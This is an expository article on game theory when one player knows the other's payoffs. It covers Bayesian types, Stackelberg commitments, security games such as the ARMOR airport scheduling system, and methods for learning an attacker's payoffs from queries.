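# Knowing an opponent's payoffs when the opponent does not know yours: what the advantage is worth and when AI systems face it

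## What it means for one player to know the other's payoffs

Game theory is the mathematical study of situations in which what each participant gets depends on the others' choices as well as its own. The participants, called players, may be people, firms, armies or computer programs. Much of the theory assumes that every player knows what the others want, but in practice this is often true of only one side. An intruder knows that the guards want to keep everything safe, while the guards can only guess which of the things they protect the intruder is after. A supplier may know from long dealings what a contract is worth to its customer, without having revealed anything about its own costs. The player who knows both sides' aims is called the informed player, and the other is called the uninformed player.

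### The basic vocabulary

A payoff is a number that measures how much a player values an outcome, and a player's payoffs for all outcomes form its payoff matrix. Textbooks usually print two players' matrices in one table. The computer scientists Letchford, Conitzer and Munagala use the game below in *Learning and Approximating the Optimal Strategy to Commit To*. One player, Row, chooses Up or Down, and the other, Column, chooses Left or Right. Row's payoff comes first in each cell.

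| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Up | 2, 1 | 4, 0 |
| Down | 1, 0 | 3, 1 |

A best response is the action that gives a player the highest payoff, given what the other player does. Column's best response to Up is Left, which gives it 1 rather than the 0 it would get from Right. Its best response to Down is Right. Row's best response is Up in either case. A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies that are best responses to each other. The only one in this game is Up with Left, which gives Row 2 and Column 1. Row can find its part of the equilibrium from its own payoffs alone, but Column also needs to know Row's payoffs to work out that Row will play Up and that it should therefore play Left.

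In a zero-sum game, one side's gain is the other's loss. The standard example is Matching Pennies, in which two players each show one side of a coin. One wins if the sides match, and the other wins if they differ. A player whose choice is predictable loses, so in equilibrium both players choose heads or tails with equal probability. Game theorists call such a plan a mixed strategy.

A maximin strategy is the strategy with the best worst case. A player needs only its own payoffs to compute it, and Shoham and Leyton-Brown (2009), in *Multiagent Systems*, recommend it to a cautious player who would rather assume nothing about the others. But this caution can mean missing a much larger payoff. In one of their examples, a player's first action yields either 100 or slightly less than 1, depending on the opponent's move, and its second yields 2 or 1 against the same two moves. Maximin selects the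 second action because its worst case is slightly better, so the player gets 2 instead of 100 if the opponent makes the first move. Knowing the opponent's payoffs would help the player predict that move. Without them, the player has no basis for a prediction, even if it is certain that the opponent is rational. In zero-sum games the player doesn't need this prediction to secure its equilibrium payoff, because John von Neumann's minimax theorem of 1928 implies that a maximin strategy guarantees exactly that amount.

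So far both players have moved at once. A commitment is a strategy, possibly randomized, that one player (the leader) fixes and the other (the follower) observes before acting. If Row commits to Down, Column does best with Right, and Row gets 3 instead of 2. Row can do even better by committing to choose between Up and Down with a fair coin. Column knows the odds but not the result of the toss, so Left and Right each give it an expected payoff of one half. If Column breaks the tie in Row's favour by playing Right, Row averages 3.5. The commitment has to be binding, because a leader who merely announced Down would always prefer to play Up, and the follower would expect this, as Conitzer (2016) points out for a nearly identical game in *On Stackelberg Mixed Strategies*.

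The 3.5 is Row's Stackelberg value, the most a leader can get by committing if the follower gives its best response. Ananthakrishnan, Haghtalab and colleagues (2024), in *Is Knowledge Power?*, write it as

$$\mathrm{StackVal}_1=\max_{x}\ \max_{y\in \mathrm{BR}_2(x)} U_1(x,y)$$

where x is the leader's strategy, U₁ is the leader's payoff and BR₂(x) is the set of the follower's best responses to x. The follower's payoffs enter this formula through BR₂ and nowhere else. What a leader needs from them is a forecast of the follower's reply to every commitment it might make; with that in hand, linear programming finds the best one.

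A player without such a forecast can fall back on a no-regret algorithm, a learning rule for repeated play whose average payoff ends up no worse than that of the best single action in hindsight. Let x_t and y_t be the two players' strategies in round t. The learner's regret after T rounds is

$$\max_{x}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big[U_1(x,y_t)-U_1(x_t,y_t)\big]$$

and the rule counts as no-regret if this sum grows more slowly than T whatever the opponent does. Against someone who shows heads 60% of the time in Matching Pennies, always showing heads earns the matching player 0.2 a round, so a no-regret learner in that seat will average at least about 0.2 in the long run. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues note that such rules exist even for a player who sees nothing except the payoff it receives each round.

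The guarantee is weaker than it may sound, because it compares Row's earnings with what another action would have earned against the same opponent moves. In the table above, Up beats Down against either reply, so a no-regret Row eventually plays Up nearly all the time. A Column that responds well then plays Left, and Row earns 2 a round when it could earn 3.5.

### Harsanyi's types

Early game theory offered little to a player who did not know its opponent's payoffs. John Nash's work of the early 1950s covered games in which players knew one another's preferences. According to Econlib, an online economics library, reading that work led the economist John Harsanyi to ask what happens when players don't know them.

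In *Games with Incomplete Information Played by "Bayesian" Players, I-III*, Harsanyi (1967) describes the obstacle as an infinite regress. Row's choice depends on what Row believes about Column's payoffs, on what Row thinks Column believes about Row's payoffs, on what Row thinks Column thinks Row believes about Column's payoffs, and so on. A model that included all these beliefs would need probability distributions over probability distributions at every level.

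Harsanyi modeled players' uncertainty about each other's payoffs as uncertainty about a random draw. Before play begins, nature draws a type for each player from a joint probability distribution that both players know. A type is one complete set of payoffs that a player might have, and in Harsanyi's full version it also includes what that player believes about the other. Each player sees only its own type, so both know the rules but neither knows the full result of the draw, much as a card player has not seen the other hands. In Harsanyi's terms, this turns a game of incomplete information into a game of complete but imperfect information, which ordinary methods can handle.

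Shoham and Leyton-Brown give an example in which nature draws one of four games, A, B, C or D, with probabilities 0.3, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4. One player learns from their type only whether the game is in the pair A and B or the pair C and D. If it is A or B, that player puts probability 0.3/(0.3 + 0.1), or three quarters, on A and one quarter on B, and chooses the action with the highest average payoff under those probabilities. When every player chooses this way, given what each possible type of the other would do, the result is a Bayes–Nash equilibrium.

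Uncertainty about payoffs can also represent other kinds of uncertainty, such as uncertainty about what an opponent is able to do. Suppose a general is unsure whether the enemy has a certain weapon. In Harsanyi's treatment, the general can assume that the enemy has it, but is unsure whether using it would give the enemy a payoff so low that it never would.

The device requires a distribution that both players share. In *Games with Incomplete Information Played by ‘Bayesian’ Players, Part III* (1968), Harsanyi separates "consistent" games, in which one underlying distribution accounts for every player's beliefs, from "inconsistent" games, in which no such distribution exists. A player may also have no basis for any odds, as when a defender meets a kind of attacker that nobody has met before. Game theorists call models without a prior distribution pre-Bayesian, and players in them must use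 worst-case rules such as maximin.

### Four kinds of knowledge about an opponent

A player that "knows its opponent" might know the opponent's payoffs, strategy, or past actions, or what the opponent knows. A player can know one of these without knowing the others, and each is useful for different things.

A player's payoffs, in the technical sense, capture both how it ranks outcomes and which gambles it would take. Shoham and Leyton-Brown remark that most people would prefer a sure payment of nearly a million dollars to an even chance of two million or nothing, so sums of money are a poor substitute for payoffs. Harsanyi makes the related point that rivals may be quite sure a player wants more money and still not know how much risk it would take to get it. Knowing an attacker's order of preference among targets is therefore useful, but it isn't enough to determine the attacker's payoff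 matrix.

Knowledge of the other's *strategy* makes the problem simple for as long as the strategy holds. A goalkeeper who knows that a kicker shoots left 70% of the time should dive left, and has no need to ask what the kicker wants. Once the kicker notices, though, the 70% is out of date, and nothing in the figure indicates what will replace it. (A follower's complete rule, with a reply to every possible commitment, would be another matter. For a leader that is as good as the payoffs, because it is the BR₂ in the formula above.)

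*Past actions* are the information an outsider can most often get. Fictitious play, one of the oldest learning rules, uses no other information about the opponent. The player counts how often the opponent has taken each action, treats those frequencies as the opponent's current mixed strategy, and plays a best response to it. If the opponent has taken one action three times and another twice, the player assumes probabilities of 60% and 40%.

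Such a record doesn't show how an opponent would respond to a move the player has never tried. Suppose Row and Column have played the game in the table a thousand times, always Up and Left, and Row is now thinking of committing to Down. If Row knows Column's payoffs, it can work out the response. Against Down, Left gives Column 0 and Right gives it 1, so Column will switch to Right and Row will get 3. If Row has only the record, it can't rule out a different Column that gets 1 from Left and 0 from Right whatever Row does. That Column would have produced the same record but would stay with Left, so committing to Down would earn Row 1 instead of the 2 it earned before. Fictitious play forecasts Left for both Columns. Unless Row learns the payoffs some other way, it can tell the two apart only by committing to something new and watching the response, which Letchford and colleagues call querying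 the follower.

A forecast based on Column's payoffs can also fail, because it assumes that Column will choose whatever gives it the highest payoff. A careless or confused Column may not. If Column knows that Row is studying its replies, it may have reason to give misleading ones.

A player's payoff also depends on *what the other knows in turn*. In the version where both players move at once, Column played Left because it knew Row's payoffs. If Column did not know them and thought Up and Down equally likely, Left and Right would each be worth one half to it, and if it leaned even slightly towards expecting Down, it would play Right. Row would still play Up and would now get 4. Row would know nothing new, so the whole gain would come from Column's ignorance. Any measure of what an informed player's advantage is worth has to separate the value of the player's own knowledge from the value of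 the opponent's ignorance. Each player may also be unsure how much the other knows. In Harsanyi's example of two competing firms, each has some idea of the other's costs, but neither knows how much the other has found out about its own.

### Three information structures

Researchers have modeled the asymmetry in different ways, and a theorem about one model may not hold in another. Three of these models matter most.

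Knowledge of payoffs can be called *one-sided* when the informed player knows both payoff matrices and the uninformed player knows only its own. The guards and the intruder fit this pattern. So does a construction by Ananthakrishnan and colleagues, in which nature picks one of two games with equal probability. Only the informed player's payoffs differ between the games, so the uninformed player cannot tell from its own matrix which game it is in. This asymmetry cannot arise in a game that both players know to be zero-sum, because each player can work out the other's payoffs by changing the sign of its own.

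In a zero-sum game, a player who knows its own payoffs also knows its opponent's, so the uninformed player must be ignorant of both. In such a *hidden game*, only the informed player knows which game the two are playing. *Efficient Strategy Computation in Zero-Sum Asymmetric Repeated Games* (2017) studies a strict form of this. The uninformed player knows the odds with which nature chose the game and sees both players' actions, but never sees what it has won or lost. It can therefore learn about the game only from the informed player's actions, and the informed player risks revealing its knowledge by acting on it. *Last Round Convergence and No-Instant Regret in Repeated Games with Asymmetric Information* (2020) uses a milder form, in which the uninformed player starts without any odds but gets full feedback after each round. It follows a no-regret algorithm against an opponent who knows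 the payoff matrix. Such an opponent could be an attacker who has stored and analysed a system's past behaviour, or a company entering a market where the existing firms' strategies and payoffs are already public.

Under *two-sided ignorance*, both players lack some information, as Harsanyi's two firms do. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues model this by giving each player a private signal about which game has been drawn. The signal is correct with some probability and is otherwise a random draw unrelated to the true game. The player whose signal is more often correct starts out better informed but may lose that advantage. In one of their examples there are two possible games, and the less-informed player has an action whose payoff is between 1 and 2 in one game and between 3 and 7 in the other. After playing that action once, it can tell from its payoff which game it is in. The opponent learns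 nothing from its own payoffs, which are identical in the two games, so the player who started out less informed is now better informed. A player who knows the whole game from the start cannot be overtaken in this way.

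## Computing what the knowledge is worth

The value of knowing an opponent's payoffs is easiest to compute when the player who knows them commits first. The follower sees the commitment before acting, so it can respond well without knowing the leader's payoffs. *Security Games with Interval Uncertainty* (Kiekintveld, Islam and Kreinovich, 2013) makes this point about attackers who watch guards before they strike. The leader therefore gains nothing from the follower's ignorance. The value of the leader's own knowledge is the best payoff it can get when it knows the follower's payoffs, minus the best it can get when it doesn't.

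### One linear program for each reply

Vincent Conitzer and Tuomas Sandholm published the standard method for a leader who knows the follower's payoffs in 2006. It uses linear programming, a technique for making a weighted sum as large as possible under conditions that are also weighted sums. The leader takes one of the follower's actions, j, and looks for the best commitment among those that make j a best response. Letchford and colleagues set out the program, which in the notation used so far is

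$$\begin{aligned}\text{maximize}\quad & \sum_i x_i\,U_1(i,j)\\ \text{subject to}\quad & \sum_i x_i\,U_2(i,j)\ \ge\ \sum_i x_i\,U_2(i,k)\quad\text{for every follower action } k\\ & \sum_i x_i=1,\qquad x_i\ge 0\end{aligned}$$

where x_i is the probability with which the leader plays its action i, and U₂ is the follower's payoff. The top line is what the leader earns on average if the follower plays j. The condition below it requires j to be at least as good for the follower as anything else it could do. The leader solves one such program for each of the follower's actions and keeps the solution that pays it most. Some of the programs may have no solution, because no commitment will induce a follower to take an action that is always worse for it than another.

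The game from the previous section needs two programs. Let p be the probability that Row plays Up. Left is a best response for Column when p is at least one half, and Row then earns 2p + (1 − p) = 1 + p, which is at most 2. Right is a best response when p is at most one half, and Row then earns 4p + 3(1 − p) = 3 + p, which is at most 3.5. Row therefore chooses the even mixture, which earns 3.5 if Column breaks the tie by playing Right. Row doesn't have to rely on that tie-break. Korzhyk, Conitzer and Parr (2010), in *Complexity of Computing Optimal Stackelberg Strategies in Security Resource Allocation Games*, note that if Row plays Up 49% of the time, Column strictly prefers Right and Row still averages 3.49.

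Letchford and colleagues also give a game with three actions on each side, which shows what the programs are searching.

| | Left | Centre | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up | 0, 1 | 1, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Middle | 4, 0 | 0, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Down | 0, 0 | 1, 0 | 1, 1 |

Each possible commitment is a point in a triangle whose corners are Up, Middle and Down. Column's payoffs divide the triangle into three regions, one for each reply, and each program searches one region. Column plays Left if Up is Row's most frequent action, Centre if it is Middle and Right if it is Down. Row would most like to play Middle against Left, which pays 4, but if it plays Middle more often than Up, Column switches to Centre. Row's best commitment is therefore to split its play evenly between Up and Middle, which pays 2 on average. The programs for Centre and Right yield only 2/3 and 1.

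In both games the best commitment lies on the border between two regions, where the follower is indifferent between two responses. Only the follower's payoffs determine where that border is, and a leader who misplaces it can lose a lot. Suppose, in the two-action game, that Row thinks Column gets 2 from Right against Down, when the true figure is 1. Row then commits to playing Up two thirds of the time, and calculates an expected payoff of 3.67. But Column responds with Left, and Row gets 1.67, less than the 2 it would have earned without commitment.

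This can't happen when the payoffs are correct. Letchford and colleagues cite a result of Bernhard von Stengel and Shmuel Zamir that the leader's payoff from the best mixed commitment is always at least as high as in any equilibrium of the simultaneous game. The leader must be able to commit to a mixed strategy, though, because a player who committed to heads in Matching Pennies would lose every time.

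### Two targets and one guard

Security games are the best-developed application of the method. A defender has fewer guards than targets and commits to a probability of covering each target. The attacker learns these probabilities by watching, then picks a target without knowing where the guards will be that day. Gan, Guo and colleagues (2019) use an example small enough to solve by hand in *Manipulating a Learning Defender and Ways to Counteract*. One guard can protect either target A or target B. The defender loses 1 if an attack on either target succeeds and nothing if it fails. The attacker gets 3 from a successful attack on A, 1 from a successful attack on B, and nothing from a failed attack.

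Let c be the probability that the guard is at A, so that B is covered with probability 1 − c. Attacking A is worth 3(1 − c) to the attacker and attacking B is worth c, so the attacker is willing to choose A as long as c is at most 3/4. If the attacker chooses A, the defender's expected loss is 1 − c, so the defender makes c as high as that condition allows. It covers A with probability 3/4 and B with probability 1/4, for an expected loss of 1/4. The other program, in which the attacker chooses B, requires c to be at least 3/4 and gives the defender an expected loss of at least 3/4, so the first solution is better.

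Both targets matter equally to the defender, so a defender who knew nothing about the attacker would have no reason to favour A. It could play its maximin strategy, covering each target half the time, and would then lose 1/2 on average whichever target was attacked. The attacker described above would choose A and expect to gain 3/2, twice the 3/4 it gets against a defender who knows the attacker's payoffs.

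Now suppose a second type of attacker has the values swapped, with 1 for A and 3 for B. The table shows the defender's expected loss for three ways of placing the guard.

| Cover of A and B | Attacker who prizes A | Attacker who prizes B | Average at even odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3/4 and 1/4 | 1/4 | 3/4 | 1/2 |
| 1/2 and 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 1/4 and 3/4 | 3/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 |

If the two types are equally likely and the defender knows only that, it loses 1/2 on average. As long as c is between 1/4 and 3/4, each type attacks its favourite target, and the average loss is half of (1 − c) + c, which is always 1/2. Outside that range, both types attack the less protected target, and the loss is more than 3/4. Knowing the odds therefore doesn't improve on maximin here. If the defender learns the type before placing the guard, it loses 1/4 in either case instead of 1/2 on average, so learning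 the type is worth 1/4.

The same calculation works for any leader and any set of types. If P(θ) is the probability of type θ and BR_θ(x) is that type's best response to the commitment x, the value of learning the type is

$$\sum_\theta P(\theta)\,\max_x U_1\big(x,\mathrm{BR}_\theta(x)\big)\;-\;\max_x\sum_\theta P(\theta)\,U_1\big(x,\mathrm{BR}_\theta(x)\big)$$

On the left, the leader picks a separate commitment for each type, and on the right, a single commitment for all types. The difference is never negative, because a leader who knows the type can still use that single commitment.

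The value of learning the attacker's type depends on how likely each type is. Let q be the probability that the attacker prizes A. If q is more than one half, the defender does best to put 3/4 of its cover on A and 1/4 on the other target. Its average loss is then 3/4 − q/2, and learning the type is worth (1 − q)/2, which is half the probability of the less likely type. When q is 0.8, the defender loses 0.35 on average and would gain 0.1 by learning the type.

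A defender who acts on a wrong belief about the attacker's type loses as much, relative to maximin, as a correct belief would have gained. If it covers A with probability 3/4 but faces the attacker who prizes B, it loses 3/4, which is 1/4 more than under maximin. With only these two types, an estimate of the attacker's type is therefore worth acting on if it is more likely than not to be right.

Even when the estimate is correct, the calculation assumes that the attacker breaks ties in the defender's favour. Against a cover of 3/4 and 1/4, the attacker who values A more gets 3/4 from either target. If A is worth 2.9 to this attacker instead of 3, it attacks B and the defender loses 3/4. Kiekintveld and colleagues object that such a tie-breaking rule is not intuitive between adversaries and depends on the attacker maximizing precisely. The defender can protect itself by accepting a loss of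 0.3 instead of 0.25. With a cover of 0.7 and 0.3, the attacker still prefers A as long as A is worth more than about 2.33 to it.

Real attackers may not maximize so exactly. *Machine Learning Techniques for Stackelberg Security Games* (De Nittis and Trovò, 2018) describes a common alternative called quantal response, in which an attacker is more likely to choose a target the more it expects to gain there, but sometimes chooses a worse one. Under the 3/4 and 1/4 cover, both targets give such an attacker the same payoff, so it would be equally likely to attack either. The defender would then lose 1/2 on average, the same as with maximin. To benefit from knowing the attacker's payoffs, the defender would have to change the cover so that the attacker prefers one target.

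### Why several types make the problem hard

When the leader knows the follower's payoffs, it can find the best commitment by solving one linear program for each follower action. Each takes polynomial time, meaning that the work grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. Conitzer and Sandholm proved that finding the best commitment is NP-hard when the follower may be one of several types, so most computer scientists believe that no polynomial-time method can solve every such problem.

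The computation is harder when the leader doesn't know the follower's type, because one commitment has to serve against every type while each type picks its own reply. If the follower has eight actions, a leader who knows its payoffs solves eight programs. With four possible types, there are 8⁴ = 4,096 combinations of replies, and the direct method needs a program for each. A fifth type would raise the number to 32,768.

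Approximate answers are also hard to find. Letchford and colleagues show this by translating into a game the problem of finding the largest set of points in a network with no connections among them. Each point becomes a follower type, and the payoffs are such that the leader can't get two connected types to both do what it wants. To find its best commitment, the leader has to find the largest unconnected set, and even approximating the size of that set is NP-hard. A simple method is to pick one of the τ types at random and plan as if the follower were certain to be that type. The guess is right with probability 1/τ, so if no outcome gives the leader a negative payoff, it expects at least 1/τ of the best possible result. No polynomial-time method can guarantee much more than that in every game, unless NP-hard problems can be solved in polynomial time, which is widely believed to be false.

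The computation is harder for a leader who has a list of possible opponent types but no odds for them, and who wants the best result against the worst type on the list. Letchford and colleagues prove that it is NP-hard even to distinguish games where this leader can guarantee itself a payoff of 1 from games where it can guarantee only 0.

Uncertainty about the *follower* makes the problem hard. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2024), in *Computing Optimal Commitments to Strategies and Outcome-Conditional Utility Transfers*, study leaders who can also promise payments, as a company does when it sets both policies and bonuses. With two players and known payoffs, solving one linear program per follower action still finds the best mixed commitment, with an added variable for the expected payment. The problem is again NP-hard if the follower's type is uncertain. If the leader has private types and the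 follower has only one, linear programming solves it in polynomial time.

Even when the defender knows every payoff, security games can also be hard to solve because the running time is polynomial in the size of the payoff table, which may be enormous. Ten identical guards can cover ten of 50 targets in about ten billion ways, and the standard program has a variable for each. Korzhyk and colleagues use a much smaller program, whose variables are the probabilities of sending each guard to each target, so this example needs at most 500 variables. When each guard covers a single target, the Birkhoff–von Neumann theorem guarantees that these probabilities can be converted into a random choice among complete assignments.

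This fails for air marshals, who fly out on one flight and back on another, so each assignment covers two targets. In one of Korzhyk and colleagues' examples, two guards with different postings must protect four targets. The program sends each guard to each of its two possible pairs of targets half the time, and by its calculation every target is always covered. But the two guards' pairs always overlap, so they can never cover more than three targets at once. Korzhyk and colleagues prove that when guards have different restrictions, finding the best commitment is NP-hard even in a zero-sum game, where the defender automatically knows the attacker's payoffs. If the guards are interchangeable and each covers a pair of targets, the best commitment can be found in polynomial time.

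### Schedules at Los Angeles airport

Although no known method was fast in every case, the police at Los Angeles International Airport began a trial in August 2007 of ARMOR, a program that chose where to put checkpoints on the roads into the airport. From that November it also assigned dog patrols to the terminals. In *Deployed ARMOR Protection*, Pita, Jain and colleagues describe the police as the leader and the attacker as a follower of uncertain type, perhaps a well-financed terrorist group or an amateur.

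The planners had no payoffs from actual attackers, so they relied on expert judgment. The figures depended on how likely a checkpoint was to catch an attacker in that road's traffic, how much damage an attack by that road could do, and the attacker's capabilities. *Deployed Security Games for Patrol Planning* (Ordóñez, Tambe and colleagues, 2012) reports that experts wrote formulas to calculate payoffs for each target from conditions such as passenger numbers, the cost of the infrastructure and the publicity an attack would bring. The police kept the formulas secret. The game was not zero-sum, because an attacker might value the publicity even if caught.

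This approach gives up any assurance that the numbers are right. Blum, Haghtalab and Procaccia (2017) write in *Learning to Play Stackelberg Security Games* that an algorithm's strategy "can only be as good as the game it receives as input". If the police misjudged which terminal an attacker most wanted to hit, ARMOR would still optimize the schedule for their mistaken estimate.

ARMOR handled several types with a single mixed-integer program, a linear program in which some variables must be whole numbers. Before a last step that makes it linear, its core is

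$$\max_{x,q,a}\ \sum_{l}p^{l}\sum_{i}\sum_{j}R^{l}_{ij}\,x_i\,q^{l}_{j}\qquad\text{subject to}\qquad 0\ \le\ a^{l}-\sum_i C^{l}_{ij}\,x_i\ \le\ (1-q^{l}_{j})\,M$$

Here p^l is the probability of attacker type l, x_i is the probability that the police choose deployment i, and R^l and C^l hold the payoffs of the police and of that type. The variable q^l_j is 1 if type l chooses target j and 0 if it doesn't, and each type chooses exactly one target. The left-hand inequality makes a^l at least as large as type l's payoff from any target. For the target it chooses, the right-hand side is zero, so a^l must equal the payoff there. For the other targets, the right-hand inequality has no effect because M is a very large number. Together the two inequalities ensure that each type plays a best response.

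The problem remains NP-hard, so a solver may take a very long time on a bad case, but it was manageable at the airport's scale. The largest game had 784 possible deployments of the dog teams and eight actions for the attacker, one for each terminal in the model and one for not attacking. Using data from a week of patrols, Pita and colleagues compared ARMOR's solver with the direct method, which solves one linear program for each combination of replies. ARMOR's solver handled four attacker types within 80 seconds. The direct method handled two, but with three or more it had not finished after 20 minutes.

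Pita and colleagues then compared ARMOR's schedules with uniform schedules, which gave every option the same probability. With one checkpoint, a 10% chance of one attacker type and a 90% chance of another, ARMOR's schedule scored −1.72 and the uniform one −2.11. On a typical Friday, three dog teams scheduled by ARMOR scored 1.37, while six teams scheduled uniformly scored −1.47. These scores were calculated from the same estimated payoffs that ARMOR used, so they are accurate only if the estimates were. Some of ARMOR's lead may also come from taking into account how much each terminal mattered to the police, which the uniform schedule ignored. A comparison with the maximin schedule, which uses only the police's priorities, would have shown how much the estimates of the attackers' payoffs added.

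When Pita and colleagues varied the probability of one of two attacker types from 10% to 90%, the recommended checkpoints hardly changed, so better estimates of the mix of attackers would have been worth little in that game. The test kept each type's payoffs fixed and therefore doesn't show how much harm an error in those payoffs would have done.

The evidence from the field is weak. Before ARMOR, the police had alternated checkpoints, opening one on one day and closing it the next, which an observer could easily have worked out. ARMOR's schedules were harder to predict. In one shift, officers used one checkpoint about 5% of the time in the first week and 24% in the second. The police were pleased with the system, which also saved them the work of writing schedules. They made several arrests at its checkpoints, typically of people trying to drive into the airport with weapons. Pita and colleagues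 acknowledge that this was not a controlled experiment. No similar checkpoints stayed on the old schedule, so nobody knows how many arrests the police would have made without ARMOR. Even a clear rise in arrests would not have shown that estimating the attackers' payoffs helped, because ARMOR introduced those estimates and proper randomization at the same time.

Other agencies adopted similar systems. Ordóñez and colleagues describe one that schedules federal air marshals, who protect tens of thousands of flights a day, and mention another for Coast Guard patrols in the port of Boston.

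### Ranges instead of exact payoffs

Experts may struggle to estimate an attacker's exact payoffs. In *Regret-Based Optimization and Preference Elicitation for Stackelberg Security Games with Uncertainty*, Nguyen, Yadav and colleagues (2014) write that in counter-terrorism, assessing the probabilities of different attacker payoffs can be nearly as difficult as assessing the payoffs themselves. Kiekintveld and colleagues ask experts only for the lowest and highest value each of the attacker's payoffs could take. The defender assumes the true payoffs lie within these ranges and chooses the cover with the best worst-case outcome.

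In the two-target game, suppose the experts are sure that the attacker values B at 1 but can say only that it values A at between 2 and 4. The worst case for a defender who concentrates on A is that the attacker values A at only 2, because it then switches to B most readily. The defender can cover A with a probability of just under 2/3 and be sure that the attack will still come there. Its loss is slightly above 1/3, compared with 1/4 if it knew the exact values and 1/2 under maximin. If the experts can say only that each target is worth between 1 and 3 to the attacker, the defender can no longer rule out an attack on either target without accepting too large a loss, so its best choice is the maximin cover. How much of the value of full knowledge the defender keeps depends on how narrow the ranges are.

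The method is fast because the players' payoffs in a security game depend only on which target the attacker chooses and whether a guard is there. Kiekintveld and colleagues' algorithm tests whether the available guards can guarantee the defender a given payoff. Each target needs enough cover either to leave the defender with that payoff if it is attacked, or to ensure that no attacker whose payoffs lie within the ranges would choose it. The algorithm takes whichever option needs less cover and adds up the total across targets. If there are enough guards, it tries a higher payoff, and if not, a lower one. The computing time grows with the square of the number of targets, so the algorithm can solve very large games. In computer experiments, using ranges was also a quick way to approximate games in which the defender has a probability distribution over the attacker's payoffs, and it gave better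 results than earlier methods.

Outside security games, ranges don't make the computation easy. Letchford and colleagues prove that finding the best worst case over ranges is NP-hard in general games. In their example, the leader gets 1 if the follower plays Right against Up or Left against Down, and nothing otherwise. The follower gets a payoff between 1 and 2 for Left against Up, another between 1 and 2 for Right against Down, and nothing otherwise. A leader who knows only the ranges does best with an even mixture, which guarantees 1/2. A leader who knew the follower's exact payoffs could get 2/3 if one was 2 and the other 1, but still only 1/2 if they were equal. Exact knowledge of the follower's payoffs is therefore worth between 0 and 1/6 in this game, depending on what they are.

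Planning for the worst case can lead to odd priorities. Nguyen and colleagues give an example in which a defender has one guard for three targets and knows the attacker's payoffs only within wide ranges.

| Target | Defender's payoff if covered | Defender's payoff if uncovered |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −6 | −7 |
| 2 | 5 | −6 |
| 3 | 3 | −5 |

The defender does very badly if target 1 is attacked, whether or not the guard is there. The worst-case rule still keeps the guard there all the time, because this raises the worst possible result from −7 to −6. Targets 2 and 3, where a guard would help more, get no protection.

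Nguyen and colleagues propose minimizing the maximum regret instead. Regret here is the amount by which a cover falls short of the best cover for the attacker's true payoffs, which is not what it means in a no-regret algorithm. A cover's maximum regret is the most that the defender could have gained by learning the attacker's payoffs before placing its guard. The worst-case rule has a maximum regret of 11, because the defender gets −6 if the attacker strikes target 2, when it might have had 5. The cover that minimizes maximum regret spreads the guard over the three targets with probabilities 0.34, 0.44 and 0.22, and lowers the maximum regret to 6.2. The defender's worst case is somewhat worse under this cover, since an attack on target 1 now gives it −6.66 instead of −6.

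The two rules agree in the two-target game. If the attacker might prize either target, the even cover has a maximum regret of 1/4 and the 3/4 and 1/4 cover has one of 1/2, so a defender who wants to limit its regret also splits the guard evenly. The rules differ when, as with target 1, guards can do little to prevent the largest losses. Minimax regret looks like the better guide there, unless the defender can't tolerate any further loss in the worst case. However, it is harder to compute, because the defender has to consider every payoff in the ranges together with the best cover for it, and Nguyen and colleagues' algorithms find approximate solutions.

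Maximum regret also helps a defender decide what to find out. Experts' time is expensive, and Nguyen and colleagues note that narrowing the ranges for its own sake often fails to reduce regret. If the attacker in the two-target game is known to value B at 1 and A somewhere between 2 and 4, learning that A is worth at most 3.5 changes nothing, because the defender's cover depends only on the lower end of the range. Learning that A is worth at least 3 cuts the defender's loss from 1/3 to 1/4. Nguyen and colleagues' procedure therefore chooses questions for the experts based on how much the answers could improve the defender's decision.

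All these methods take the attacker's payoffs from someone other than the attacker. Gan and colleagues point out that an attacker can't mislead a defender who isn't learning from its behaviour. But the defender's strategy is weaker than the one it could choose if it knew the true payoffs. Airports have little choice but to use these methods, because they have few attacks to learn from. De Nittis and Trovò observe that rangers who protect wildlife have far more data, because poachers strike often and each attack is evidence of what they want.

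## Learning the other side's payoffs from its responses

A leader who meets the same follower many times can query it by trying different commitments and observing its responses, so the leader doesn't have to rely on experts' estimates. The number of queries it needs to find its best commitment measures how hard the learning is.

The leader can't recover the follower's payoffs exactly from its responses. An attacker would make the same choices if it valued every outcome twice as much, or if it got a bonus of 5 whenever the guard was at target A, regardless of which target it struck. *Learning to Steer Learners in Games* (Zhang, Ma and Mazumdar, 2025) treats payoff matrices that differ only in these ways as equivalent. The leader only needs to find the borders between the regions where the follower gives different responses. Once it knows them, it can solve the same linear programs as a leader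 who knew the payoffs from the start.

### Binary search with two targets

In a variant of the earlier game with one guard and two targets, a successful attack on A is still worth 3 to the attacker, but a successful attack on B is worth 2 instead of 1. The defender knows only that each value is 1, 2 or 3. The attacker switches from A to B when c, the probability that the guard is at A, rises above 3/5.

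With only two places for the guard, the possible commitments form a line from c = 0 to c = 1. The attacker strikes A at one end and B at the other, so the border is somewhere between them. The defender queries the midpoint, keeps the half that contains the border, and repeats.

| Cover of A | Attack | Border lies between | Defender's expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | A | 1/2 and 1 | 1/2 |
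| 3/4 | B | 1/2 and 3/4 | 3/4 |
| 5/8 | B | 1/2 and 5/8 | 5/8 |
| 9/16 | A | 9/16 and 5/8 | 7/16 |

If both values are whole numbers from 1 to 3, the only possible border between 9/16 and 5/8 is 3/5. The defender can now cover A with probability just under 3/5 and lose slightly more than 2/5 a round, compared with 1/2 under maximin. The defender's expected losses over the four queries total about 2.31, compared with 2 for four rounds of maximin. The defender makes up the difference within four more rounds.

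More precise payoffs require more queries, but not many more. Ten queries locate the border to within about a thousandth of the line, and twenty to within about a millionth. If each payoff takes L bits to write down, the number of queries is roughly proportional to L. Bacchiocchi, Bollini and colleagues (2024), in *The Sample Complexity of Stackelberg Games*, end their search as the defender did here. Once the interval can contain at most one fraction of the allowed precision, they compute that fraction exactly.

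A defender can easily miss a narrow region. Suppose the attacker can also strike a target C, which the guard can't protect, for a payoff of 1.21. At c = 3/5 the attacker expects only 1.2 from A or B, so it strikes C whenever c is between about 0.597 and 0.605. A defender who had never seen an attack on C and set c at 0.599 would cause one. Random queries would take about 120 tries on average to hit this region. A binary search that checks each time whether the attacker still strikes A would end at about 0.597 and find that the attacker strikes C just above that value.

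### More actions on each side

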